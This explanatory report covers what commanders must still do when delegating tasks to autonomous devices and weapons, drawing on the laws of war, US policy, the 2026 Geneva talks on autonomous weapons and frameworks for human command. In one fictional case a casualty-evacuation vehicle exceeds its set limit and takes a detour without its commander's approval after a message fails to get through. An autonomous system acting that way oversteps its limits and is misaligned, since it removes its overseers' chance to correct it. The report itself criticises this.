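# What a Commander Must Still Do When Delegating to an Autonomous Device: Frameworks for Assessment

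## What does a commander keep when handing a task to a machine?

Armed forces work by delegation. A commander gives a subordinate the authority to carry out a task within limits, but stays responsible for the task. The subordinate has nearly always been a person, but may now be an autonomous device, a machine that, once activated, carries out a task by responding to its surroundings without a person directing each step. Examples include a ground vehicle that finds its own way to a field hospital and a missile that searches for a radar and homes in on it. The commander must still do certain things, or make sure that someone does them, and these are the retained functions. Soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers have proposed frameworks that name these functions and are meant to let an assessor check them.

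### Delegation between people

Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to hold a bridge until a supply column has crossed. The sergeant now has authority to place people and to open fire. The lieutenant can leave the details to the sergeant because the sergeant is trained, understands why the bridge matters, and has a legal duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to fire on refugees.

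A commander who delegates a task remains responsible for it. In *The Soldier's Share*, a paper on military ethics, Schieman argues that soldiers and the commanders who direct them always share responsibility for killing in war. His hardest example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who, with other soldiers, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had entered the army on a waiver for his criminal record, and he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wished to kill. Schieman does not lessen Green's guilt, but he holds the chain of command culpable too, because it left Green in combat duties despite overwhelming evidence that he could not kill discriminately. A commander is therefore responsible for choosing the subordinate as well as for giving the order.

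That part of the argument carries over to machines easily, but much of the rest does not. Training has a rough counterpart in testing, but a device has no moral understanding, by which Schieman means the ability to spot what matters morally in a situation and give it proper weight. Lundgren and Wood (2026) make the more general point in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people make choices, while machines only execute processes. A device also has no legal duties. According to the *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), the laws of war bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". Engineers can program a device to hold its fire under stated conditions, which is useful, but someone wrote that limit in advance, and it covers only the situations they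 thought of.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded from this that sufficiently autonomous weapons should be illegal, because if one committed a war crime, nobody could fairly be blamed, whether engineer, commander or machine. He assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, from its own ends, no one else is responsible for the act. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, since soldiers fight under direction and for the ends of a political community. The people who delegate to a device are responsible for it.

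The reply identifies someone who is answerable for the harm, but it doesn't establish that this person could have known what the device would do. Schieman concedes that sophisticated weapons demand more foresight and competence. Much of the following list of retained functions is an attempt to specify what meeting those demands involves.

### Command, control and intent

Military writers distinguish between command and control, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Command is the authority to direct a force and give it a purpose, together with responsibility for what the force does. Control is narrower and consists of directing and correcting the execution. A pilot who steers a drone by joystick has a great deal of control but perhaps no command, while the general who sent the squadron commands it with perhaps no control over the flying. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad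 and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and both makes decisions and leads.

An officer can command without constant contact. Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja point out in *Command in the Age of Autonomy* that the higher levels of a chain of command are almost always remote from the units that execute their orders. But some connection must remain between the officer and the subordinate's actions. They find this connection easy to see in a remotely piloted craft, arguable in a craft that follows a program written by military personnel, and uncertain in one that learns from its environment. The Australian Defence Force has declared command a human function that machines cannot perform, which settles who the commander is but leaves open how much of a machine's behaviour still counts as commanded.

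Many Western armies practise, or at least profess, mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. The commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets how much risk they may take, and leaves the method to them. The central document is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state (the Australian version also outlines the method). The intent is useful when the plan no longer fits the situation. For example, a sergeant at a bridge who knows that the purpose is to get a column across will realise that the bridge no longer matters if the column turns back.

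Hepworth and colleagues reproduce Bunker's earlier assessment of whether each of these principles works with a machine. Competence and risk acceptance get a "yes". Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative get "yes and no", depending on the context. Mutual trust gets a "no" because a commander can gain confidence in a machine from its record, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. The "yes" for risk acceptance looks generous. Software can calculate a probability of loss and compare it with a threshold, but a person chose the threshold, and other people suffer the loss.

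Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their hopes with a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, over a partly covered route, with orders to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle gives a back-brief, repeating the mission, route and main constraints so that the commander can catch a misunderstanding. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle sends a message that does not get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while the vehicle is still on its way, and approves it.

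Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working between human and machine. But the order did not say what to do if the link failed, and the vehicle's software kept it going when it received no answer. Most people would want that when a soldier is dying aboard and the vehicle exceeds its limit by two percentage points. It is more worrying if the vehicle carries a weapon, because the limit loosens just when nobody can correct the device.

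### Weapons that select their own targets

When a commander uses an autonomous weapon system, the delegated task includes choosing what to attack. The US Department of Defense defines such a system as one that, once a person activates it, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions". Selecting means determining which object or person the weapon will attack, and engaging means carrying out the attack. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), software identifies a target from sensor inputs such as camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes, and the weapon then fires without a person's approval.

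The category is older and wider than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. Lundgren and Wood note that it includes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, as well as missile interceptors and even landmines. They think the definition is too broad for most purposes but a sound base for adding detail. An important clarification for commanders in the Geneva draft is that a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, so describing a target in advance is not the same as selecting it.

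The group has since replaced that draft with a final report, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its characterisation, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without their human operator intervening.

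People often classify these weapons by the human's role. A human is "in the loop" if the device cannot attack until a person approves the particular target. A human is "on the loop" if the device attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if nobody can step in after activation.

Each label gives a person's position at one step but doesn't describe the work they do there. "In the loop" applies both to an officer with twenty minutes, a live picture and a map of the nearby houses, and to an operator who presses "accept" for the fortieth time in a shift. "On the loop" doesn't specify whether the supervisor has time to stop anything. Autonomy can also enter at any phase of an attack, which planners divide into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood consider a device that tracks a target a person has already identified much less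 fraught than one that finds a target and passes the tracking to a person. A single label for the whole weapon doesn't show that difference, or who chose the area, the hours and the class of target, although those choices may determine most of what happens.

### The radar search

In an invented case, a commander orders an uncrewed aircraft to search a bounded area for two hours and attack any air-defence radars transmitting there. A village lies at the edge of the area, and the radio link to the aircraft may fail.

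This aircraft is an autonomous weapon system under the US definition because the commander specifies a class of target and a place, and the software chooses which radar to attack and when. A human is "on the loop" while the link holds and someone at headquarters can call off an attack, and "out of the loop" if the link drops. The label changes even though the order, the aircraft and the radars stay the same, and neither label helps the commander decide before take-off what to do about the village.

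The laws of war give a better idea of what needs deciding. Three of their rules apply to every attack, and the Geneva draft names all three. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the steps attackers must take, so far as feasible, to spare civilians, including warning them where circumstances permit.

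Distinction is fairly easy to apply to a transmitting air-defence radar, because it is military equipment with a recognisable signal. Proportionality is harder to assess, because the signal shows that a radar is there but not who is near it. A mobile radar that stood alone in a field when the device took off may be beside a village school ninety minutes later, still transmitting the same signal.

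Working through the order from planning to aftermath gives a first list of the functions a commander retains. The commander need not perform each one personally. A lawyer may do the legal analysis, and a test team may run the trials. Hepworth and colleagues cite a shorter list for mission command: establishing intent, determining roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. It is probably shorter because a human subordinate already has much of what it leaves out, such as a sense of what is lawful. Someone has to supply this separately when the task goes to a machine.

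1. Set the purpose. Perhaps the radars matter because a rescue helicopter must cross the area that evening. The aircraft may have no way to use this reason, but its supervisors do. If headquarters cancels the flight, they know that the attacks have lost their point.

2. Set the limits. The Geneva draft lists the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The order in the case fixes the first three and leaves out the fourth, so the aircraft may attack as often as it has munitions. The commander also has to decide how far the boundary should stand back from the village.

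3. Choose a suitable device. This is the lesson of the Green case applied to equipment. The commander needs evidence that this aircraft can tell an air-defence radar from, say, an airport's, and that it keeps to its boundary when an enemy jams its navigation.

4. Judge lawfulness. The draft calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular with regard to the effects of identification, selection and engagement. Here the commander is judging two hours of possible attacks at once, and has to ask whether a judgement made at take-off will still be right at minute 119. If it may not be, the limits are too wide.

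5. Monitor. Someone has to watch whether the assumptions behind the order still hold, which takes more than watching the aircraft. Villagers may flee into the search area while every instrument on board reads normal.

6. Intervene. A supervisor may need to redirect the aircraft, suspend its attacks or end the mission. The draft asks for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. With an unreliable link the second option matters more, because an order to stop may never arrive. The commander has to settle beforehand whether an aircraft out of contact turns back, circles without attacking, or carries on. If it carries on, everything rests on the limits and the legal judgement made before launch.

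7. Account for the result. Afterwards someone must find out what the aircraft hit, report it, and answer for it. According to the draft, responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Massingham and colleagues quote a Canadian general, Ray Crabbe, for whom command includes accountability for orders issued and also for "orders not issued". In the radar search, that would include an instruction for the lost link that nobody thought to give.

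## Which duties do law and state policy leave with the commander?

Some of the functions listed for the radar search are legal duties, while others are just good practice or appear only in particular states' policies. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to it, but many of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law. The treaty's drafters had soldiers, pilots and staff officers in mind, and did not specify whether anything other than a person could perform the duties. A commander using an autonomous device therefore has to ask whether a person must perform each duty and, if so, whether they must do it during the attack.

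### Precautions in attack

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. It then places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. They must not launch an attack that would breach proportionality.

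The commander and the staff are the ones who plan or decide, so these duties belong to people. But someone with a duty to verify need not do all the checking in person. Artillery officers have long fired at targets they never saw, relying on a forward observer's reports. The commander in the radar search relies on a library of radar signals and on the analysts who compiled it. Article 57 makes the commander answerable for whether the checking was enough, but it doesn't specify how much of it a person must do.

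The commander must meet all three duties before launch. An artillery shell lands so soon after the decision to fire that the target has little time to change. The uncrewed aircraft may strike two hours after the decision, and whether the commander has verified the target by then depends on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't help much. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander can verify a class of target in a given area once, before take-off. If each strike is an attack, someone has to verify the objective and weigh the civilian harm each time, and no person does so during the flight. Lawyers have not settled the point. Treating the mission as one attack seems reasonable if it is short and covers a small area, but not if it is a month of strikes across a province.

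The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies if it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause doesn't specify who must act, so software that aborts a strike when a radar stops transmitting might fulfil part of the duty. The commander probably must still arrange beforehand for someone or something to notice the facts that would require cancellation, and for a way to act on them. If the radio link may fail, that arrangement has to be on board the aircraft. On a narrower reading of "apparent", the duty would not arise if the aircraft's camera recorded a crowd beside the radar but the software didn't look for crowds and nobody at headquarters was watching the feed. A commander could then avoid the duty by leaving the monitor unattended, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care.

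The commander can give the village the required warning before take-off, though this loses some surprise. Article 57 also requires attackers who can choose between several objectives for a similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. In the radar search, the software selects the target. Unless it can rank radars by the danger to people nearby, the commander has to make that choice in advance, for instance by drawing the boundary to exclude radars close to the village.

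### A judgement for each target?

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that none of these rules requires human judgement in targeting decisions. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis that either a person or a machine could complete, and thinks weapons may one day do it at least as well as people. If he is right, insisting on a person could lead to more civilian deaths. He also notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the Geneva talks take place, had not acknowledged that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. He thinks their views differ too widely to claim that a prohibition already exists. Weapons of this kind are already in service. One he cites is the Harpy NG, an Israeli drone that can loiter for up to nine hours over an area that people designate and attack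 enemy radars there, much as the aircraft in the radar search would.

Jensen's argument works best for verification, because a test team can compare how often a device and a trained operator mistake an airport's radar for a military one. It is harder to apply to proportionality, which compares civilian harm with military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the plan. Destroying a radar brings a large advantage while the rescue helicopter still has to cross the area, and a much smaller one once it has returned. The aircraft can't determine this from the radar's signal, so someone has to give it a value or a threshold, and in doing so judges a whole class of cases in advance. Jensen's reading therefore removes the need for a person at each target, but a person still makes the judgement. His claim about how well machines might do the analysis is also about the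 future, so a commander who relies on it today needs evidence about the particular device.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the rules require context-specific judgements from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. It doesn't infer from this that someone must steer or approve every strike. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts with no official status, records delegations' statements in Geneva during the last week of the talks. The ICRC's delegate agreed with several states that humanitarian law (the laws of war) requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The British delegate similarly argued that Article 57 calls for judgements about expected effects and anticipated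 advantage, and that armed forces apply those judgements by placing controls on the weapon and on how they use it.

Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, because in air defence threats may arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The objection is sound for air defence but much weaker for a two-hour search, where there is plenty of time to intervene while the link holds. Canada's position allows for both cases, since people decide how much control the circumstances call for and may exercise it directly or indirectly, before or during the attack.

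Neither Jensen nor the ICRC thinks the law requires a person to approve each radar. They disagree about whether a person must judge the particular attack, including its place, time and surroundings, or whether a machine could in principle do that too. On the ICRC's view, the commander can't launch the aircraft based on its test record alone, however good, because the record doesn't cover the circumstances of that attack.

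### The freedom not to attack

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make a more ambitious case for human control. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a device might be more precise than soldiers and better at following the law. Even so, they object that the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them. A soldier with a lawful target in view can hold fire out of mercy, or for some other reason that no manual would list. A device that attacks whatever meets its criteria always uses force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to refrain fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

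To turn this moral argument into law, Shany and Shereshevsky look first at humanitarian law. They think its most general principles offer some support. One such principle, which the Geneva draft repeats, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. But a principle this general is a weak basis for such a specific demand, and they themselves discuss the legal risks of relying on such principles.

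They find more support in human rights law, which protects dignity and forbids states to take life arbitrarily. But under the rule of *lex specialis*, law made for a particular situation takes priority over general law, and in battle the more specific law is usually humanitarian law. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it looked to humanitarian law to decide whether a killing in war is arbitrary. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the drafters of humanitarian law did not anticipate weapons that choose their own targets, so human rights law might count as the more specific law on this new concern.

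This argument concerns where the law could go more than what it already requires of a commander. Shany and Shereshevsky fairly call meaningful human control a "new and potentially revolutionary legal requirement". The argument is stronger for weapons that target people than for weapons that target equipment, although equipment usually has people near it. A pilot who saw young conscripts eating lunch beside the radar van might wait ten minutes, but the aircraft in the radar search would wait only if the commander had ordered some restraint beforehand. The hardest question for their view is whether restraint ordered in advance, for a whole class of targets, is enough to preserve the freedom they value. If it is, careful limits would satisfy them. Otherwise, they would need a person to consider each target, which is more than the ICRC asks of commanders.

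### Article 87 and the people around the device

Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the laws of war by armed forces under their command and other people under their control, to suppress breaches where necessary, and to report them. Commanders must also ensure that their subordinates know their obligations. A commander who is aware that subordinates are about to commit a breach, or have committed one, must take steps to prevent it and, where appropriate, begin disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

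A person must perform these duties, because the article assigns them to commanders by office. Only some of the work takes place during an operation. The commander gives instruction beforehand, intervenes as soon as he or she knows of a problem, and handles reporting and discipline afterwards.

Article 87 covers the conduct of persons, so the commander's duty to supervise applies to the operator, the maintenance crew and the analyst who loads the signal library, but not to the autonomous aircraft. If a subordinate deliberately widens the search area to include the village, the commander has a clear duty under Article 87. That duty does not arise if a software fault lets the aircraft stray over the boundary, because no person has committed a breach. The commander must still act, because Article 57 requires constant care and the cancelling of attacks that have gone wrong.

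### "Under the command" of a suitable person

Under the law of the sea, a vessel counts as a warship only if it is under the command of an officer commissioned by its government, and the traditional rules for military aircraft contain a similar condition. Only warships and military aircraft may lawfully carry out attacks at sea or from the air, so an uncrewed vessel that is not under anyone's command in the required sense might have no right to fight, even if it shoots accurately.

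In *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie ask whether this condition limits the use of autonomous devices. They follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words. But armed forces have understood "command" in various ways, and neither the context of the phrase nor the purpose of the treaties gives a conclusive answer. They therefore turn to the drafting history and to what states have done since. They conclude that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the right question is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

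This fits how people command crewed ships. A sleeping captain still commands the ship, because the officer of the watch follows the captain's standing orders and knows what the captain wants. If "under the command" meant that the captain made every decision, a ship would lose its warship status whenever the captain slept. If the rule doesn't require personal oversight, something else must connect the commander to what the craft does, and the commander's intent is the obvious candidate.

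This test is harder to apply to a device, however. An officer of the watch can notice that the standing orders no longer serve their purpose and wake the captain, but the aircraft cannot consult the commander while its link is down. If headquarters cancels the helicopter flight during that time, the aircraft goes on attacking radars as ordered, although the attacks no longer serve the commander's purpose. The attacks fulfil the intent if it is "destroy radars transmitting in this area until four o'clock", but not if it is "get the helicopter across". A commander could therefore pass the test easily by stating a narrow intent, or fail it because circumstances changed and no one could tell the device. The test is more useful if the commander records, before launch, the purpose and the events that would make the task pointless, so that an assessor can compare the device's behaviour with them.

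Passing this test doesn't make a particular attack lawful. A warship under impeccable command can still shell a hospital.

### Why superior responsibility fits a device badly

Superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, makes a commander criminally liable for certain crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if forces under their effective control committed crimes, the commander knew or should have known of the crimes, and the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to refer the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

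Almost every part of the doctrine of command responsibility assumes that the subordinate is a person. War crimes require a guilty state of mind, and an autonomous aircraft that hits a school has none, so there is no subordinate's crime for which to hold the commander responsible. A commander also can't punish the aircraft or hand it to a prosecutor. The duty to prevent still applies, since a commander can ground a device known to misidentify targets, but it is only one element of the doctrine.

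Even so, some lawyers want to extend the doctrine. Shany and Shereshevsky note that Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, writing about autonomous cyber weapons in 2020, proposed a form of commander liability for what autonomous weapons do. The proposal is attractive because it would address a gap in liability. Someone who personally commits a war crime must, as a rule, have intended the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, but a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes on the lower standard of "should have known". A commander who carelessly supervises soldiers who murder civilians may therefore go to prison, while one who carelessly launches a badly tested device that kills as many may have committed no international crime.

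Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* states the main objection in its title. The doctrine of superior responsibility exists because a superior has authority over other people who can themselves obey or break the law. A commander who launches a device is better described as an attacker than as an attacker's superior. That seems right, but it has the uncomfortable result of leaving the careless commander outside the doctrine. Superiors are still liable in the ordinary way for human subordinates who use a device to commit crimes. Carelessness that falls short of an international crime is left to national military law, which can punish neglect of duty, and to the state's responsibility for what its armed forces do. Extending criminal liability further would require a new rule.

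### The American directive

Because treaty law leaves so much open, a commander may in practice work from national policy. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The department can change it again without asking Congress, so any reference to its wording always needs a date.

The 2023 version requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate. American diplomats have explained in Geneva that the level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgement over the use of force differs from manual control of the weapon. A commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where, when, why and against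 what to use the device. By that standard, the commander in the radar search could exercise appropriate judgement entirely before take-off.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This default is safer than that of the fictional evacuation vehicle, which exceeded its limit and carried on when no answer came. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and comply with the laws of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the forces receive them.

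Most of this work falls to designers, testers and officials in Washington. The directive requires the weapon's design to allow the commander to exercise judgement, but relies on general duties of care to govern the judgement itself. A commander could not learn from it whether two hours is too long for a search beside a village.

### What the Geneva group agreed

The Geneva group's non-binding report of September 2026 comes closer to listing what states expect of the human. UNODA (2026), the United Nations office that services the talks, lists a June version of the text and two draft reports between the December 2025 draft and the final report. The December draft named five measures through which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The list for the radar search already draws on the draft's provisions for a human legal assessment within a responsible chain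 of command, limits on scale, and a means of deactivation. The draft also barred the system from significantly changing its mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention, and called for a defined perimeter and a restriction of targets to military objects.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the same general structure when he presented the adopted report to the United Nations meeting that prepared the Review Conference: a requirement of control and human judgement, a specification of how people exercise it, and a set of measures. But delegations had made many changes in between.

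| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the requirement | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law the user must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Permitted targets | Military objects | Restriction gone by July |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits on scale | Missing from the chair's suggestions in the last week; the ICRC and several states asked for it back |
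| Understanding of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limits and effects | States should ensure that people can understand its use and effects |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not listed | Added by July |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States shall refrain | Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |

Delegations argued over the requirement's new name because the change in word order could affect how people interpret it. Israel's delegate said that "human judgment and control", as a single phrase, could lead people to think it means continuing control over the weapon while it operates. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. For the commander in the radar search, the change makes it easier to argue that setting good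 limits before launch is enough. Bangladesh shared this concern, warning that if people may exercise control "indirectly", their involvement could become merely remote or procedural.

The loss of the restriction on targets may matter more in practice. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to limit these weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and returns to its normal route before the strike. The restriction would allow attacks on an air-defence radar but not on a civilian airport's radar that the enemy is using temporarily. Without it, a commander may add the airport radar to the target list, subject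 only to the general rules on attack. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the July draft did not contain one.

The chair explained the change about understanding on 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript. He said states cannot easily ensure that anyone understands a weapon, but they can ensure that people are able to. This is realistic, but it lowers the demand, because a manual and a training course may make a device understandable without the commander having understood it. The December draft called for training the chain of command, which is the natural remedy, but only if someone tests whether the training worked. Chile's delegate raised a related concern, according to the transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, that the revised draft no longer put explainability on a par with predictability, reliability and traceability.

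The deleted paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons would have affected a commander only indirectly, through the weapons available. The chair removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil, Cuba and New Zealand were among those that regretted the deletion.

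Before adoption, the chair also recorded how the group understood its characterisation of these weapons. The characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, he also distinguished a class of targets, within which the system determines what to attack, from a specific group of targets that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. An aircraft ordered to attack any air-defence radars transmitting in the area stays within the characterisation, but one ordered to attack the four radars of one battery that a reconnaissance team has just found might fall outside it. A commander who does more of the selecting may therefore avoid conditions that apply to a commander who does less, which seems sensible.

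Delegations disagreed on how far the measures are binding. The ICRC insisted that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary, and pointed out that the text sets no maximum area or duration. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects only what each state already owes under its own treaties and custom, and that the wording on control and human judgement creates no new standard. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves. Two commanders using the report could therefore send the same aircraft on the same search, one treating a limit on duration as an obligation and the other as advice.

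Even critics thought the text worth keeping. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty called the combination of prohibitions and regulations, with its emphasis on the human role, a valuable framework. After the adoption, Austria said that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the text to be the basis for treaty negotiations.

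### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed on a two-year process. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention.

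The conference settled on the verb "develop" as a compromise because some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate". A majority of countries wanted a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which drew on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The conference president expected the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states can regulate instead.

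Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, although the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. Until the process produces a binding rule, a commander's legal duties come from existing treaties and custom, and from whatever the commander's own state adds.

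## How do frameworks built on military command divide the functions?

The law leaves a commander much freedom in how to prepare, limit and supervise a device. Several writers on military command have tried to structure those choices. They start from what a commander does in any operation, then ask how much of that work people can finish before launch, how much the device can do, and what someone must still do while it is deployed.

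### Van Creveld's eight functions

In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld divided command into eight functions. A headquarters collects information about its own forces, the enemy, the weather and the terrain, and finds ways to store, filter and display it. It assesses the situation, analyses its objectives and looks for alternative ways to reach them. It then makes a decision, draws up a plan, and writes and sends orders, checking that they arrive and are properly understood. Finally, it monitors the execution, and the feedback starts the cycle again.

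*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) divides each of van Creveld's functions between the people who prepare an advance control directive and the device that operates under it. The directive is a document, agreed before deployment, that authorises and limits what the device may do later. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes it as a way for people to stay responsible for devices that act too fast for anyone to follow, too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or in such numbers that nobody can watch them all.

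| Function | People, before deployment | Device, during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Assemble past data and likely conditions | Senses current conditions and notes differences from that data |
| Store, filter and display it | Build a simulated battlefield | Processes data on board |
| Assess the situation | Work through scenarios at different speeds | Compares the situation with those scenarios |
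| Analyse objectives and means | Set the actions open to the device | Uses a predetermined means, given the latest data |
| Decide | Set options and the conditions that trigger them | Decides within them, for example after losing fuel |
| Plan | Set the sequence of actions | Carries out the sequence |
| Give orders and check understanding | Rehearse the orders with the device in simulation | Executes them within the parameters |
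| Monitor and start again | Adjust the parameters after simulated runs | Records its actions and hands over the record when contact resumes |

People do a version of each function in advance, mostly in simulation, and the device does a narrower version in the field.

The last row departs furthest from van Creveld. His cycle works because feedback reaches someone who can change the next order. Under Devitt's directive, monitoring only gives the commander a record after the mission, which can improve the next mission but can't correct this one. This is because she designed the directive for periods when people cannot communicate with the device. The aircraft in the radar search is in contact for at least part of its two hours, so its commander would also need to supervise it in the ordinary way.

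Van Creveld's functions describe how a headquarters handles information, and none of them covers judging lawfulness or answering for the result. Hepworth and colleagues apply Alberts and Hayes's four functions to mission command. These include setting constraints, which van Creveld does not list separately, but they omit checking that the recipient understood the order. That check matters a great deal with a device, because software may simply act on its interpretation of an order that a puzzled sergeant would usually ask about.

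### A directive modelled on end-of-life care

Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. Devitt borrows their structure, in which a person decides now about later events that may involve suffering and death, and remains responsible for the decision when those events occur.

Such a directive needs more than a signature to be valid. It carries more legal weight if the patient was mentally capable, understood the possible treatments and discussed them at length with medical experts. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. A commander who signs after seeing only the favourable test results has not freely authorised what follows, and whoever withheld the other results shares the blame.

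The planning team therefore includes the commander, legal advisers, technology and simulation experts, decision scientists and experienced operators. In simulation, they slow down a fast system or speed up a slow one until people can follow and judge its choices. The commander who signs needs intimate knowledge of the device. More senior commanders need a summary of its main decision points and generally accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. Devitt rejects collective responsibility for the team because she thinks other countries can judge the legitimacy of an act of war only if specific people answer for it.

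She suggests nine headings for the directive. Three describe the device, the conditions in which it can operate, and the missions and parameters that the commander authorises. Two cover the legal framework and the commander's goals, values and appetite for risk. One separates the manufacturer's responsibility for the functions it designed from the commander's responsibility for the behaviour he or she authorised. The other three cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged device, and records for later review.

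Planners also have to think about what the device will not do. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel comes across a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard. It could help them, but doing so would give away its position. If nobody considered this possibility beforehand, the vessel will probably carry on with its mission, and the commander is responsible for that omission too.

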